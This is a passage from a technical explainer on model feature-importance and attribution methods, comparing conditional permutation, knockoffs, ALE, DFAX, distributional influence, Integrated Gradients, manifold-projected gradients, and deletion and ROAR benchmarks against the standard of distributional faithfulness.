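In the example, x2 = 0.95 becomes 1.64, and the prediction for x1 is 1.56. Adding a typical residual of 0.31 gives 1.87, which converts back to 0.97. This last step only returns values from within the column's real range.

If a Gaussian copula describes the features, the new records provably follow the same distribution as the original ones. This condition is much weaker than requiring normal features, but it excludes some kinds of dependence, such as when the data lie on a circle. In that case, x2 determines the size of x1 but not its sign, so the best prediction of the transformed x1 is always zero and the residual equals the transformed value itself. The procedure is then the same as ordinary shuffling and moves nearly every record off the circle.

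Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features. *Panning for Gold* (2016) developed the version that works with any model, to find relevant features among many candidates, such as genetic variants in Crohn's disease. Without looking at the answers, the analyst generates knockoffs such that swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged. A knockoff therefore relates to the other features as the original does, but adds no extra information about the answer. The analyst then gives the model both versions and keeps the features that are clearly more important to the model than their knockoffs, which limits the expected share of false discoveries.

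To measure the importance of feature j, an analyst can replace it with its knockoff in each record. Knockoffs are constructed so that swapping a feature with its knockoff leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the edited records have the same distribution as the originals. Borgonovo and colleagues transform the features to a normal scale, generate knockoffs there, and convert them back. The same guarantee holds if the data follow a Gaussian copula.

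### The simulation repeated with restricted replacements

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation with both methods. They again used 2,000 records, tested the models on 2,000 new ones, and averaged over 50 runs. Because they knew the true function, they could also calculate the score each feature should get under exact conditional replacement.

| | x1, x2 | x3, x4, x5 | x6 | x7 | x8 | x9 | x10 |
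|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Correct score at correlation 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.107 | 0.240 | 0.375 |
| Correct score at correlation 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.112 | 0.253 | 0.395 |

The link between x1 and x2 should not affect the scores of the other features, so the 5% rise in the last row is probably simulation error.

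With ordinary shuffling at a correlation of 0.9, the scores of x1 and x2 rose in the random forest but stayed close to 0.167 in the linear model and the neural network. Hooker and Mentch had found inflated ranks in networks too. The results may differ because of how well the networks learned the function. The networks in the rerun had a mean squared error of about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise, so they had learned the linear formula almost exactly where there were data. They seem to have continued it into the corners. The forests had an error of 0.12.

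Knockoffs and residual shuffling on the normal scale both gave the linear model and the network scores close to the correct ones in the last row. The forest's scores also fell but varied more. Conditional replacement keeps the edited records in regions where the forest had training data, but it cannot correct the forest's mistakes there.

A test on real data shows that linear regression can be badly affected too. Borgonovo and colleagues trained three models on the Boston Housing data, which contain 506 house values in thousands of dollars. The linear regression included products of pairs of features and was the most accurate of the three, with an R² of 0.92 on test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised its squared error by about 220, whereas guessing the average value for every house would give a total error of 84. With residual shuffling on the normal scale, the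 increase was 0.72.

SHAP's Shapley values for this regression were just as strange. The model valued one house at 6.0, close to its real value of 8.8, but the property tax rate had a Shapley value of 448. The model valued one of the edited records used to compute this number at about −1,000. Products of features fit well where there are data, but can become very large when one factor changes without the other. The neural network and the random forest were less affected, although the network's score for access to highways was still about four times as high with ordinary shuffling as with restricted shuffling.

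### What conditional replacement leaves out

In the rerun, x1 has a coefficient of 1 and a correct conditional score of 0.033, which is lower than the score of x7, whose coefficient is 0.5. This is what conditional replacement is supposed to measure. If x2 already reveals most of x1, there is little left to redraw. For a linear model with two standard normal features and correlation ρ, Zhu and Apley give the conditional permutation score of feature j as

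2β_j²(1 − ρ²)

As ρ approaches 1, a feature's score under conditional replacement falls to zero, however large its coefficient is. In the two-copy example, x2 determines x1 exactly, so conditional replacement puts back the same value and both features score zero for every k. The measure is distributionally faithful, but an analyst who deleted every feature with a score of zero would lose all the information about the answer.

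She can avoid this by shuffling correlated features as a group. If she shuffles both columns of the two-copy data together, every edited record stays on the diagonal and the squared error rises by 1/6, whatever k is. In the ten-feature simulation at a correlation of 0.9, shuffling x1 and x2 together gives a score of about 0.63, well above the score of x10. The group score doesn't separate the influence of the individual features, and the edited records are realistic only if the group is roughly independent of the remaining features.

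Whether a low score for a duplicated feature is a mistake depends on what the score is for. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, imagine a company that has developed two screening tests for a disease and can use only one. It should choose the test more strongly associated with the disease, even if the two tests largely agree. If doctors already use a third test and the company wants to add one of its own, it should choose the one that contributes more beyond the existing test. Conditional replacement measures this added contribution. In genetics, researchers may prefer ordinary permutation scores because, as *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* points out, a cluster of correlated markers with high scores can help them locate the variant responsible.

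Debeer and Strobl treat these questions as two ends of a scale. Their software lets the user set how strongly another feature must be associated with feature j before the procedure conditions on it. With a strict threshold, the procedure conditions on few features and gives scores close to those from ordinary permutation. If it conditions on every other feature, the cells of the grid become so small that shuffling has little effect.

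The other drawback of conditional replacement is that it requires a model of the features, which can be wrong. For the zoning feature in the Boston data, residual shuffling gave 0.72 and knockoffs gave 54, although both methods used the same regression and the same transformation to normal scores. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) compared three conditional methods on simulated data in which features 3 and 4 mattered and the others were only correlated with them. The paper's own method, which trains a random forest to generate realistic records, came close to the correct relative scores. Another method gave feature 3 a score of zero, and the third hardly corrected the ordinary scores. On real data, an analyst would not know which method to believe, but she can at least check the new records before using them by training a classifier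 to distinguish them from real ones.

### Accumulated local effects

Conditional replacement causes a different problem in plots. Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing each ICE line only over the values that are plausible given the record's other features, but they warn that averaging these shortened lines could be "strongly misleading". In the two-copy example, each line shrinks to the single point where v = t, and the averages form a line that rises from 0 to 1 for both features. At k = 0 the model doesn't use x2, but the plot would show the output rising with x2 because the average at each higher v is taken over different records, which have higher values of x1.

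Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots avoid this by averaging changes in the output within each record. Apley and Zhu introduced them in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016). For a smooth model, the curve for feature j is

ALE_j(v) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂x_j | x_j = z ] dz, from the feature's lowest value up to v

At each value z, the method averages the model's slope over the records that really have that value. It then adds up these average slopes from left to right. To estimate the curve from data, the analyst

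1. divides the range of feature j into K intervals that contain about the same number of records;
2. moves feature j to the right end of its interval in each record, then to the left end, and subtracts the second output from the first;
3. averages these differences within each interval;
4. adds up the averages from left to right, and shifts the curve so that its mean is zero.

Computing the whole curve takes two model runs per record, while a partial dependence curve takes one run per record for every plotted value. The method doesn't require a model of the features because it uses the real records in each interval.

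Zhu and Apley turn the curve into an importance score by taking its variance over the data. If the model is a sum of separate functions of the features, this score is the variance of feature j's own function, even when the features are correlated. A feature the model doesn't use always scores zero. But because the curve is an average, it can hide interactions, where a feature raises the output for some records and lowers it for others. They also join the changes for individual records into many separate curves and measure the variance across all of them. One version of this method can overstate importance in random forests, whose predictions jump irregularly between nearby inputs.

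They tested the scores on neural networks trained on 200 records. The two features were nearly equal, with independent errors of 0.05 added to each, and the true function was x1 + x2². The table gives the square roots of the scores over 100 training samples. The first two rows show means, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | ALE | Permutation | Marginal Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.288 (0.036) | 0.474 (0.130) | 0.301 (0.067) |
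| x2 | 0.307 (0.031) | 0.513 (0.187) | 0.328 (0.132) |
| Sample with the largest gap between x1 and x2 | 0.202 and 0.379 | 0.201 and 0.930 | 0.689 and 0.005 |

The correct ALE and Shapley values are about 0.29 and 0.30, and the correct permutation scores are 1.4 times as large. All three methods were roughly right on average, but in one sample the Shapley scores suggested that the network hardly used x2. ALE was much more stable, which fits Zhu and Apley's explanation that the networks predict well near the data and badly farther from it.

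ALE still depends on what the model does just outside the data. In the two-copy example, its curves have slopes of 1 + k and −k, and the scores are (1 + k)²/12 and k²/12, exactly half the permutation scores. Narrower intervals don't help. With K equal intervals, each step leaves the diagonal by at most 1/K, but ALE adds up K steps, so k contributes the same amount to the total. ALE is therefore not distributionally faithful when one feature determines another. It works in Zhu and Apley's simulation because the errors of 0.05 spread the data around the diagonal, so the training data contained some information about the slopes that ALE uses.

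Borgonovo and colleagues tried two other scores based on ALE in the ten-feature simulation. One averages the squared changes across the intervals. Its values and ranking were far from the correct conditional ones. For a linear feature with coefficient β, this score is β²/(2K²), where K is the number of intervals, so its size depends mostly on K. The other score averages squared slopes and ranked x1 and x2 level with x3, x4 and x5. This ranking is wrong under the conditional standard, since x1 and x2 should score much lower, but it is the one Zhu and Apley want, because all five features have the same coefficient.

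### Scoring features without editing any input

In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2025) avoid choosing a replacement value. They define feature attribution so that a score is valid only if the data distribution supports it, and they exclude any method that builds explanations from synthetic records. The usual ways of computing SHAP do not meet this standard.

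Their own method, DFAX, uses the classifier's predictions on real data. To explain why a record x belongs to a predicted class, it looks at one feature at a time:

score of feature s = (density of x_s among records predicted to be in the same class) − (density of x_s among all other records)

DFAX gives a feature a high score if its value is common in the predicted class and rare elsewhere. Once the analyst has the predictions, she doesn't need to run the classifier again. If we turn the two-copy models into classifiers by testing whether the output is above 0.5, they all make the same predictions on the data, so DFAX gives both features the same score for every k.

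DFAX is distributionally faithful, but it measures association with the prediction, so it can give a nonzero score to a feature that the classifier ignores. It can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that A and B are each 1 or −1 at random, and that the predicted class depends on the sign of A × B. Each value of A is equally common in both classes, as is each value of B, so both features score zero for every record even though together they determine the class.

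Li and Ting compared DFAX with five other methods on ten datasets of tables, text and images. In the deletion test, they replaced features with random numbers, starting with those the explanation ranked highest, and tracked the predicted probability of the original class. A good explanation should make this probability fall quickly, so lower scores are better. DFAX averaged 0.32, compared with 0.46 for the best rival and 0.57 for a random ranking. The insertion test restores features in the same order, so higher scores are better. DFAX scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the best rival and 0.58 for a random ranking.

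Both tests run the classifier on the kind of synthetic record that Li and Ting's definition rules out for building explanations. Li and Ting reply that they use masking only to evaluate a finished explanation. But Shanklin and colleagues' warning about off-distribution inputs still applies, because the random replacement values don't preserve the correlations between features. A method could score well by finding the features whose replacement produces the strangest records.

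## Measuring influence with derivatives at real inputs

DFAX avoids synthetic records by making no edits. Another option is to make the edits vanishingly small by using derivatives. A derivative is the rate at which the output changes as one feature moves slightly away from its real value, and an analyst can compute it at a real input without choosing a replacement value. Distributional influence, which Leino and colleagues designed with distributional faithfulness in mind, is an average of derivatives at real inputs.

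### Distributional influence

To use the measure, the analyst chooses a quantity of interest, a distribution of interest and a slice of the network.

The quantity of interest, here called f, has the same role as in QII. It can be the score for "cat", to explain why the network calls a photograph a cat, or the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog", to explain how the network tells cats from dogs.

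The distribution of interest, P, supplies the inputs to average over, such as all photographs of cats.

A slice cuts the network in two at some layer. The lower part, h, turns an input x into a list of activations z = h(x), the outputs of that layer's units. The upper part, g, turns the activations into the quantity of interest, so f(x) = g(h(x)). To study the inputs themselves, the analyst lets h return x unchanged.

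The influence of unit j is then

χ_j = E[ ∂g/∂z_j at z = h(x) ], with x drawn from P

For example, let f = x² and let P consist of the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability. The derivatives are 2, 4 and 6, so the influence of x is 4.

### The axioms and the uniqueness proof

Leino and colleagues prove that for input features, this is the only measure that meets the following conditions:

- **Linear agreement.** If the model is linear, the influence of each feature is its coefficient.
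- **Distributional marginality.** If two models have the same derivative with respect to a feature at every input that P produces, the feature has the same influence on both.
- **Distribution linearity.** If P is a mixture of other distributions, influence over P is the same mixture of the influences over them. If 70% of the photographs show cats and 30% show dogs, the influence over cats has a weight of 0.7.

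Distributional marginality is meant to provide distributional faithfulness. It relaxes a principle from game theory that applies only when the derivatives match at every conceivable input, including those that P never produces.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose that P always produces the same input a, and let c be the derivative of f with respect to x_i at a.
2. Consider the linear model c·x_i. By linear agreement, the influence of x_i on it is c.
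3. This model and f have the same derivative at a, which is the only input that P produces. By distributional marginality, the influence of x_i on f is also c.
4. Any other distribution is a mixture of distributions that each produce a single input. By distribution linearity, the influence over it is the average of the derivatives.

Two further conditions extend the result to units inside a network. Slice invariance requires that a unit's influence not depend on how the analyst divides up the rest of the network, as long as the unit computes the same thing and affects the output in the same way. Preprocessing applies when the other inputs exactly determine one input. If a developer deletes that input and has a unit inside the network compute it instead, the unit must have the same influence that the input had.

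To find the influence of unit j, the proof describes the network by a new slice that contains the whole input x and the activation z_j. By slice invariance, changing the slice doesn't change the unit's influence. Preprocessing then lets the proof treat z_j as one more input, and the influence of an input is already known to be the average derivative.

### The VGG16 experiments

In 2018, Leino and colleagues tested the measure on VGG16, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In one example, they used it to find the unit in a middle layer that did most to make the network output "sports car" rather than "convertible". In most of the photographs, this unit responded to the top of the car.

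They made most of their measurements on a later layer with 4,096 units. For five randomly selected classes, they set units to zero in order of influence and recorded how fast the predicted class's score fell. A single ranking for the whole class worked almost as well as a separate ranking for each photograph. This was not true of pixels, which they ranked by Integrated Gradients. This makes sense because a pixel that shows a pelican's beak in one photograph may show the sky in another.

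They then set every unit to zero except those with the strongest positive and negative influence on a class, and used the reduced network to detect that class. They compared it with the full network and with a detector built from the most active units. The table gives recall, the share of a class's photographs that each version recognised.

| Class | Full network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
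|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Precision was 1.0 in every case, so no detector accepted a photograph from another class. The detectors chosen by influence used less than a quarter of the layer, and as little as 1% of it could match the full network. Detectors chosen by activation needed at least half. A unit can be very active on photographs of pelicans without raising the score for "pelican" much.

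Leino and colleagues also reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for one class at every number of units they tried. The full layer scored 0.69. The 16 units with the most positive influence scored 0.76 on their own, and the best combination, 512 positive and 512 negative units, scored 0.94.

These scores come from real photographs with known labels, so they are good evidence that a small part of the layer is enough to recognise a class. They are weaker evidence about how the full network reaches its decisions. A single unit often has an activation of zero, but probably no real photograph sets these 4,080 units to zero at once, and the later layers may respond unpredictably when they are. Part of the gain in recall may also come from lowering the scores of other classes, since the network predicts "chainsaw" only if that class gets the highest of 1,000 scores.

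The test that removes units in order of influence has the same weakness. Leino and colleagues used it to validate a measure meant to respect the distribution, but the test may go outside that distribution. Sarpong and Commey warn that when a score falls after this kind of edit, the network's poor performance on unfamiliar inputs may explain the whole drop.

### Large changes and Integrated Gradients

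A derivative describes only small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a model that has one feature:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although lowering x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. If a lender approves everyone who earns more than $50,000, the derivative with respect to income is zero for almost every applicant, even though every decision depends only on income, and averaging over more applicants doesn't change this. For decision trees, whose outputs change only in jumps, the derivative is zero wherever it exists.

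Their solution, Integrated Gradients, averages the derivative along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the real input x, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′) dα, for α from 0 to 1

In the example, let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. The score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

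For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, so the path consists of darkened versions of the photograph. With other data, the path can include less realistic inputs. For example, the midpoint between the records of a man who is not pregnant and a woman who is pregnant describes a patient who is half male and half pregnant. If the data lie on a circle, a straight line between two data points leaves the circle immediately.

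Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms partly because tests that alter an image's pixels can lower a network's score "simply because the network has never seen anything like it in training". They also suspected that Shapley values could mislead for the same reason.

Later methods change the path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) replaces the straight line with a shortest path under a distance computed from the model's derivatives. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) builds its path from genotypes found in the people studied. It also describes work on images in which researchers train a generative model of the data and integrate along the surface that model has learned.

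### The dispute over completeness

Distributional influence does not satisfy completeness. Google researchers Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) object to this in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, using the example of a network that computes y = −x and then returns y. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The influence of unit y is +1, which they consider the wrong sign. Their alternative, conductance, measures how much of the Integrated Gradients score passes through a unit, and gives −1.

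Leino and colleagues reply that attribution is meant to divide an output among the units, while influence is meant to measure how sensitive the output is to each unit. They see no reason why sensitivities should add up to the output. They add that even attribution methods need not satisfy completeness. For example, game theorists use two well-known indices of voting power, but only one satisfies completeness, and the right choice depends on how independent the voters are.

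The example supports their reply. The correct sensitivity is +1 because raising y raises the output. But y fell, which lowered the output by 1, so the correct attribution is −1. Adding up the influences of input features would often make no sense, because one may be in risk per dollar and another in risk per year. Someone who wants to know how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction still needs an attribution.

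Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared the measures on 100 ImageNet photographs. They removed filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image, and measured how much the score of the predicted class fell. The fall correlated more strongly with conductance (0.79) than with influence (0.49). Removing the ten filters with the highest influence changed the prediction for only 5 of the 100 photographs, whereas removing the filters with the highest conductance changed it after 3.7 filters on average.

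Removing a filter sets its activation to zero, so the effect depends on how active the filter was. Influence excludes the activation by design. The derivative multiplied by the activation had the highest correlation, 0.92, although Dhamdhere and colleagues caution that the test artificially favours it. They also averaged influence along the path from a baseline to each photograph, so they did not test the class-wide averages over real photographs that Leino and colleagues recommend.

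### Later uses of the measure

Some of the same researchers soon used influence to improve a classifier. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) studied classifiers that predict a class more often than it occurs. It traced part of this bias to many weak features that training had weighted too heavily, and used influence to choose which ones to remove. In a VGG16 network trained to predict whether people had labelled a celebrity's face "attractive", removing the chosen features eliminated 95% of the bias. This reduction was measured from the classifier's predictions on real photographs, so it does not depend on whether the influence scores were good explanations.

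When the group turned to language, it no longer averaged over real inputs. In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) studied how a language model matches a verb to a singular or plural subject. Their distribution of interest was the straight line from the midpoint between the model's embeddings of a noun's singular and plural forms to the embedding of the form used in the sentence. They acknowledge that the midpoint usually doesn't correspond to any English word.

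In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured influence along a line from the embedding of the symbol that marks a hidden word to the embedding of the real input. They found that most of the important influence in BERT, Google's language model, travels through connections that copy a word's representation from one layer to the next. These connections made up 75.4% of the steps on the paths they identified.

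Measuring influence along a path has some of the advantages of Integrated Gradients. For example, it can detect effects that the derivative at the input misses. But most points on the path are not embeddings of any word. Leino and colleagues let the analyst choose any distribution of interest, so their definition allows unreal inputs.

### The derivatives of the two-copy models

Even when every input is real, the measure can depend on behaviour that the data do not determine. Consider again the two-copy models f_k = x1 + k(x1 − x2), which all return t at every real input (t, t). Their derivatives are

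∂f_k/∂x1 = 1 + k and ∂f_k/∂x2 = −k

These derivatives are the same at every input, so averaging doesn't change them. The influence of x1 is 1 for f_0 and 10 for f_9, although the two models agree on all the data. Distributional influence is therefore not distributionally faithful here.

A partial derivative compares a real input with very close neighbours that differ in one feature, and these data contain no such neighbours.

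The axioms allow this because distributional marginality compares the models' derivatives on the data, not their outputs. The derivatives of f_0 and f_9 differ, so the axiom does not require equal scores. Linear agreement even requires unequal scores for the models x1 and x2, which are both linear and agree on the data. The feature x1 must have an influence of 1 on the first model and 0 on the second, so no measure that satisfies linear agreement can be distributionally faithful on these data.

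The preprocessing axiom applies only to this kind of data, where the other inputs determine one input. In the two-copy example, we can delete x1 and add a unit z that copies x2. The network then computes (1 + k)z − k·x2. Its only input is x2, and it returns x2 for every k, so all these networks now agree on every possible input. The axiom still requires the influence of z to be 1 + k. This number correctly describes how the upper part of the network uses z, but no input can make z differ from x2. The proof for internal units also relies on treating z_j as an extra input that x determines exactly.

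Integrated Gradients has the same problem even when its path stays on the data. The path from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (t, t) runs along the diagonal, and every point on it is real. The scores are (1 + k)t for x1 and −kt for x2. They add up to t for any k, but the split between the features depends on k. Keeping the path on the data may also solve only part of the problem when the data lie on a curved surface. The model's outputs along the path fix the total, but derivatives in directions that leave the surface can still affect each feature's share.

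*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports almost the same calculation for forecasting models. Its data contain two successive values of a series, the second always a fixed multiple of the first. One model uses only the second value, and another adds a term that is zero on the data, as in the two-copy example. Under the paper's criterion, models that agree on the support must get identical scores. But the plain derivative gave the first value a score of 0 in one model and 0.25 in the other, and Integrated Gradients gave it 0 and 0.20.

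The paper treats zero as the correct score for the first value in both models, because the first value adds nothing once the second is known. The first value also determines the second, so by the same rule both should score zero, as they do under conditional replacement.

### When derivatives at real inputs are safe

These failures depend on the data lying on a line. Suppose instead that the support is full-dimensional, in the sense that almost every real input is at the centre of a small ball that lies entirely within the support. Two smooth models that agree on the support agree throughout each ball, so they have the same derivatives at its centre. Distributional influence then depends only on what the model does on the distribution.

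Normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9 satisfy this condition. A table fails it if one column is an exact function of the others, or if a column contains only categories or whole numbers. For example, the derivative with respect to a gender column coded as 0 or 1 describes what the model would do if gender were 0.01, which no training record contains.

Trained models rarely agree exactly, so it also matters whether a small difference in outputs can produce a large difference in scores. Let p be the density of the distribution of interest, and suppose that it is smooth and falls to zero at the edges. For models that do not grow too fast, integration by parts gives

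E[∂f/∂x_i] = −E[ f(x) × ∂ log p(x)/∂x_i ]

The right-hand side uses only the model's outputs on the distribution. For two standard normal features with correlation ρ, it follows that if the outputs of two models have a root-mean-square difference of d, their average derivatives differ by at most

d / √(1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.9, this bound is 2.3 times d, so models that nearly agree get nearly the same scores. At a correlation of 0.9999, it is 71 times d, and the guarantee is of little use. The closer two features are to being copies, the more the average derivative depends on tiny differences between the models.

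A small change to a model's output can greatly change its derivative at a single input. For example, adding 0.001·sin(1000·x1) to a model never changes its output by more than 0.001, but it can change the derivative by as much as 1. Averaged over a wide distribution, these changes to the derivative cancel out. Averages over a class or a dataset are therefore more reliable than the derivative at one photograph, provided that the features are not too strongly dependent, but pixels usually are.

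Like ALE curves, these averages can hide interactions, because positive and negative derivatives cancel. In the A × B example that DFAX could not handle, both features also have an influence of zero.

### Projecting onto the data's own directions

The gradient is the list of a model's derivatives with respect to all its features. When the data lie on a surface, Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface, in what are called the tangent directions at each real input. Their extension theorem shows that training does not determine the other part, which is perpendicular to the surface.

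In the two-copy example, the gradient is (1 + k, −k) and the only tangent direction is (1, 1). To project the gradient onto this direction, we replace both entries with their average, ((1 + k) − k)/2 = 1/2. The projected gradient is therefore (1/2, 1/2) for every k. Projection makes the derivative distributionally faithful, because the derivative along the surface depends only on the model's outputs on the data.

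Anders and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bank whose model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a column for taxes, which are always 0.4 times income, and includes the term 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) in the formula. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and an auditor looking at the derivatives would conclude that gender hardly matters. After projection, the original and modified models have the same derivatives of 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes.

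They also trained image classifiers to give misleading explanations. A map of the derivatives showed the number 42 whatever the photograph, while accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. After projection, the maps from the original and altered networks looked similar again. They had much less success when they trained networks to distort the projected maps directly.

For real data, someone has to estimate the tangent directions. Anders and colleagues used two methods:

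- For handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, they found each image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a flat surface through them. For the clothing pictures they gave this surface 30 dimensions.
- For the colour photographs in CIFAR-10, an image's nearest neighbours were not slight variations of it. They instead trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. The derivatives of the rebuilt image with respect to the code show how the image can change while remaining realistic, and they kept the directions with the largest changes.

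The second method took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe the task for ImageNet as expensive and challenging. If the estimated surface is wrong, projection may keep directions that training did not constrain or discard ones that it did. They could not be sure that points on the Integrated Gradients path were on the surface, so they used the tangent directions at the real input for the whole path.

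The share of the gradient that projection removes depends on the network. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured this on digits they generated themselves, so they knew the surface exactly. The surface had 10 dimensions, and each image had 1,024 pixels. In an ordinary network, the part of the gradient along the surface was on average 0.31 times as long as the whole gradient, compared with about 0.1 for a random direction. Roughly nine-tenths of the gradient's squared length was therefore perpendicular to the surface. Training the network to resist adversarial inputs raised this ratio of lengths to 0.68.

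High accuracy does not guarantee that the gradient lies along the surface. Bordt and colleagues found that the share of the gradient along the surface rose early in training, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. They also proved that a classifier can label all test data correctly while nearly half of its gradients are exactly perpendicular to the surface.

In the user study, participants found the part along the surface much more structured than the perpendicular part, preferring it in 580 of 600 comparisons. But this preference doesn't show that the part along the surface explains the model's decision. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random direction along the surface, unrelated to the model, also looks structured.

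Like conditional scoring, projection can credit features the model doesn't use. For k = 0, it gives x2 half the credit. The projected gradient also depends on the units of measurement, because changing them changes which directions are perpendicular. Suppose we record the second copy in hundredths, so that x2 = 100t. The tangent direction is then (1, 100), and the projected gradient of the model x1 is about (0.0001, 0.01). When t rises by 0.1, x2 rises by 10, and these derivatives assign 99.99% of the change in the output to x2, which the model ignores. Pixels share a scale, but for a table with incomes in dollars and ages in years, the analyst has to choose the scales before projecting, and the data don't determine which scales are right.

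## Removing parts of images and text, and training the model for it

People who read explanations of a model's predictions on images and text usually want to know the effects of larger changes than a derivative describes, such as whether a network would still classify a photo as a pelican if the beak were removed. Researchers also use such removals to evaluate explanations, because nobody knows the correct importance scores for a photo.

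### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test starts with an explanation that ranks the parts of an input. The analyst

1. removes the highest-ranked part, for example by turning those pixels black or putting a mask token, a symbol for a missing word, in place of a word;
2. runs the model again and records its score for the class it first predicted;
3. continues down the ranking until nothing is left;
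4. plots the scores and measures the area under the curve.

A smaller area is better, as in Li and Ting's tests of DFAX. An insertion test restores the parts to a blank or blurred image in the same order, so a larger area is better.

For text, researchers often use two tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which Shanklin and colleagues compared. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence falls when the analyst removes the words the explanation highlights, and sufficiency is how much it falls when the analyst keeps only those words. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

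Sarpong and Commey warn that when a model's score falls after part of the input is removed, this may be because the edited input is unfamiliar rather than because information was lost. Removal can also add information. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that distinguishes black cats from white ones. Turning pixels black to remove them may make the network more confident that the cat is black.

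In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Sara Hooker and colleagues (2018) measured how much a network's accuracy can fall because altered images are unlike its training data. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph with a constant colour, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs damaged the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained enough information to classify most of them, but the first network had never learned to use it.

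How an analyst removes words also affects the result. *ICE* (2026) tested explanations of seven large language models by comparing each with random ones. Changing only the removal method shifted the faithfulness score by up to 44 percentage points. Deleting words usually gave higher scores than other methods on short texts and lower scores on long texts. In a third of the configurations, the explanations did worse than random ones.

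### Retraining without the removed parts

One response is to train a new model without the removed features. For tables, statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out ("covariate" is another word for feature). The analyst deletes a column, trains a model on the remaining ones, and measures how much the error on held-out data rises compared with the original model. Neither model receives an edited record.

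Suppose the answer is a linear function of two standard normal features with correlation ρ. Deleting feature j and retraining the model then raises the squared error by β_j²(1 − ρ²), half the feature's score under conditional permutation. In the two-copy example, either column is enough to predict t, so both features score zero. The scores don't depend on k, because the analyst runs f_k only on real data. The score measures what a feature adds to the data for a given training method, and is weak evidence of how a particular model uses it.

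An image has too many pixels to train a new network for each. Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, therefore removes many at once, and tests explanation methods rather than single features. For each method, they

1. ranked the pixels of every training and test image by importance;
2. replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour;
3. trained new networks from scratch on the altered training images, five times for each setting;
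4. measured accuracy on the altered test images.

A better method should make accuracy fall more. They tested 18 methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, which required 540 altered datasets. Three basic methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did no better than a random ranking. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, did far better. Classic SmoothGrad, which averages such gradients, did worse than a single gradient.

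Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanations. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information.

This distinction matters in their own artificial example, which has 16 features. Only four contain the signal z that determines the answer, but all 16 share a much larger source of noise. When they removed the other twelve first, a linear model's accuracy soon fell, but a retrained model's did not. They take the linear model's fall in accuracy as wrongly suggesting that the twelve features matter. But a model can use features that contain no signal. If x1 = z + noise and x2 is the same noise, the best model is x1 − x2, and removing x2 brings the noise back. The least-squares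 model in their example uses the twelve features in this way. Its fall in accuracy therefore correctly shows that it relies on them, while the retrained model shows that the noise can also be cancelled without them.

### Benchmark scores that improve for the wrong reason

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that an explanation can score better on ROAR by ignoring the model. Suppose the input is two independent random bits, and the correct answer is the first bit. Half of the models use the first bit and half use the second, and an accurate explanation names the bit that its model uses. Removing the named bit then removes the answer only half the time. An explanation that always names the first bit removes the answer every time, so it scores higher on ROAR, although it contains no information about any model.

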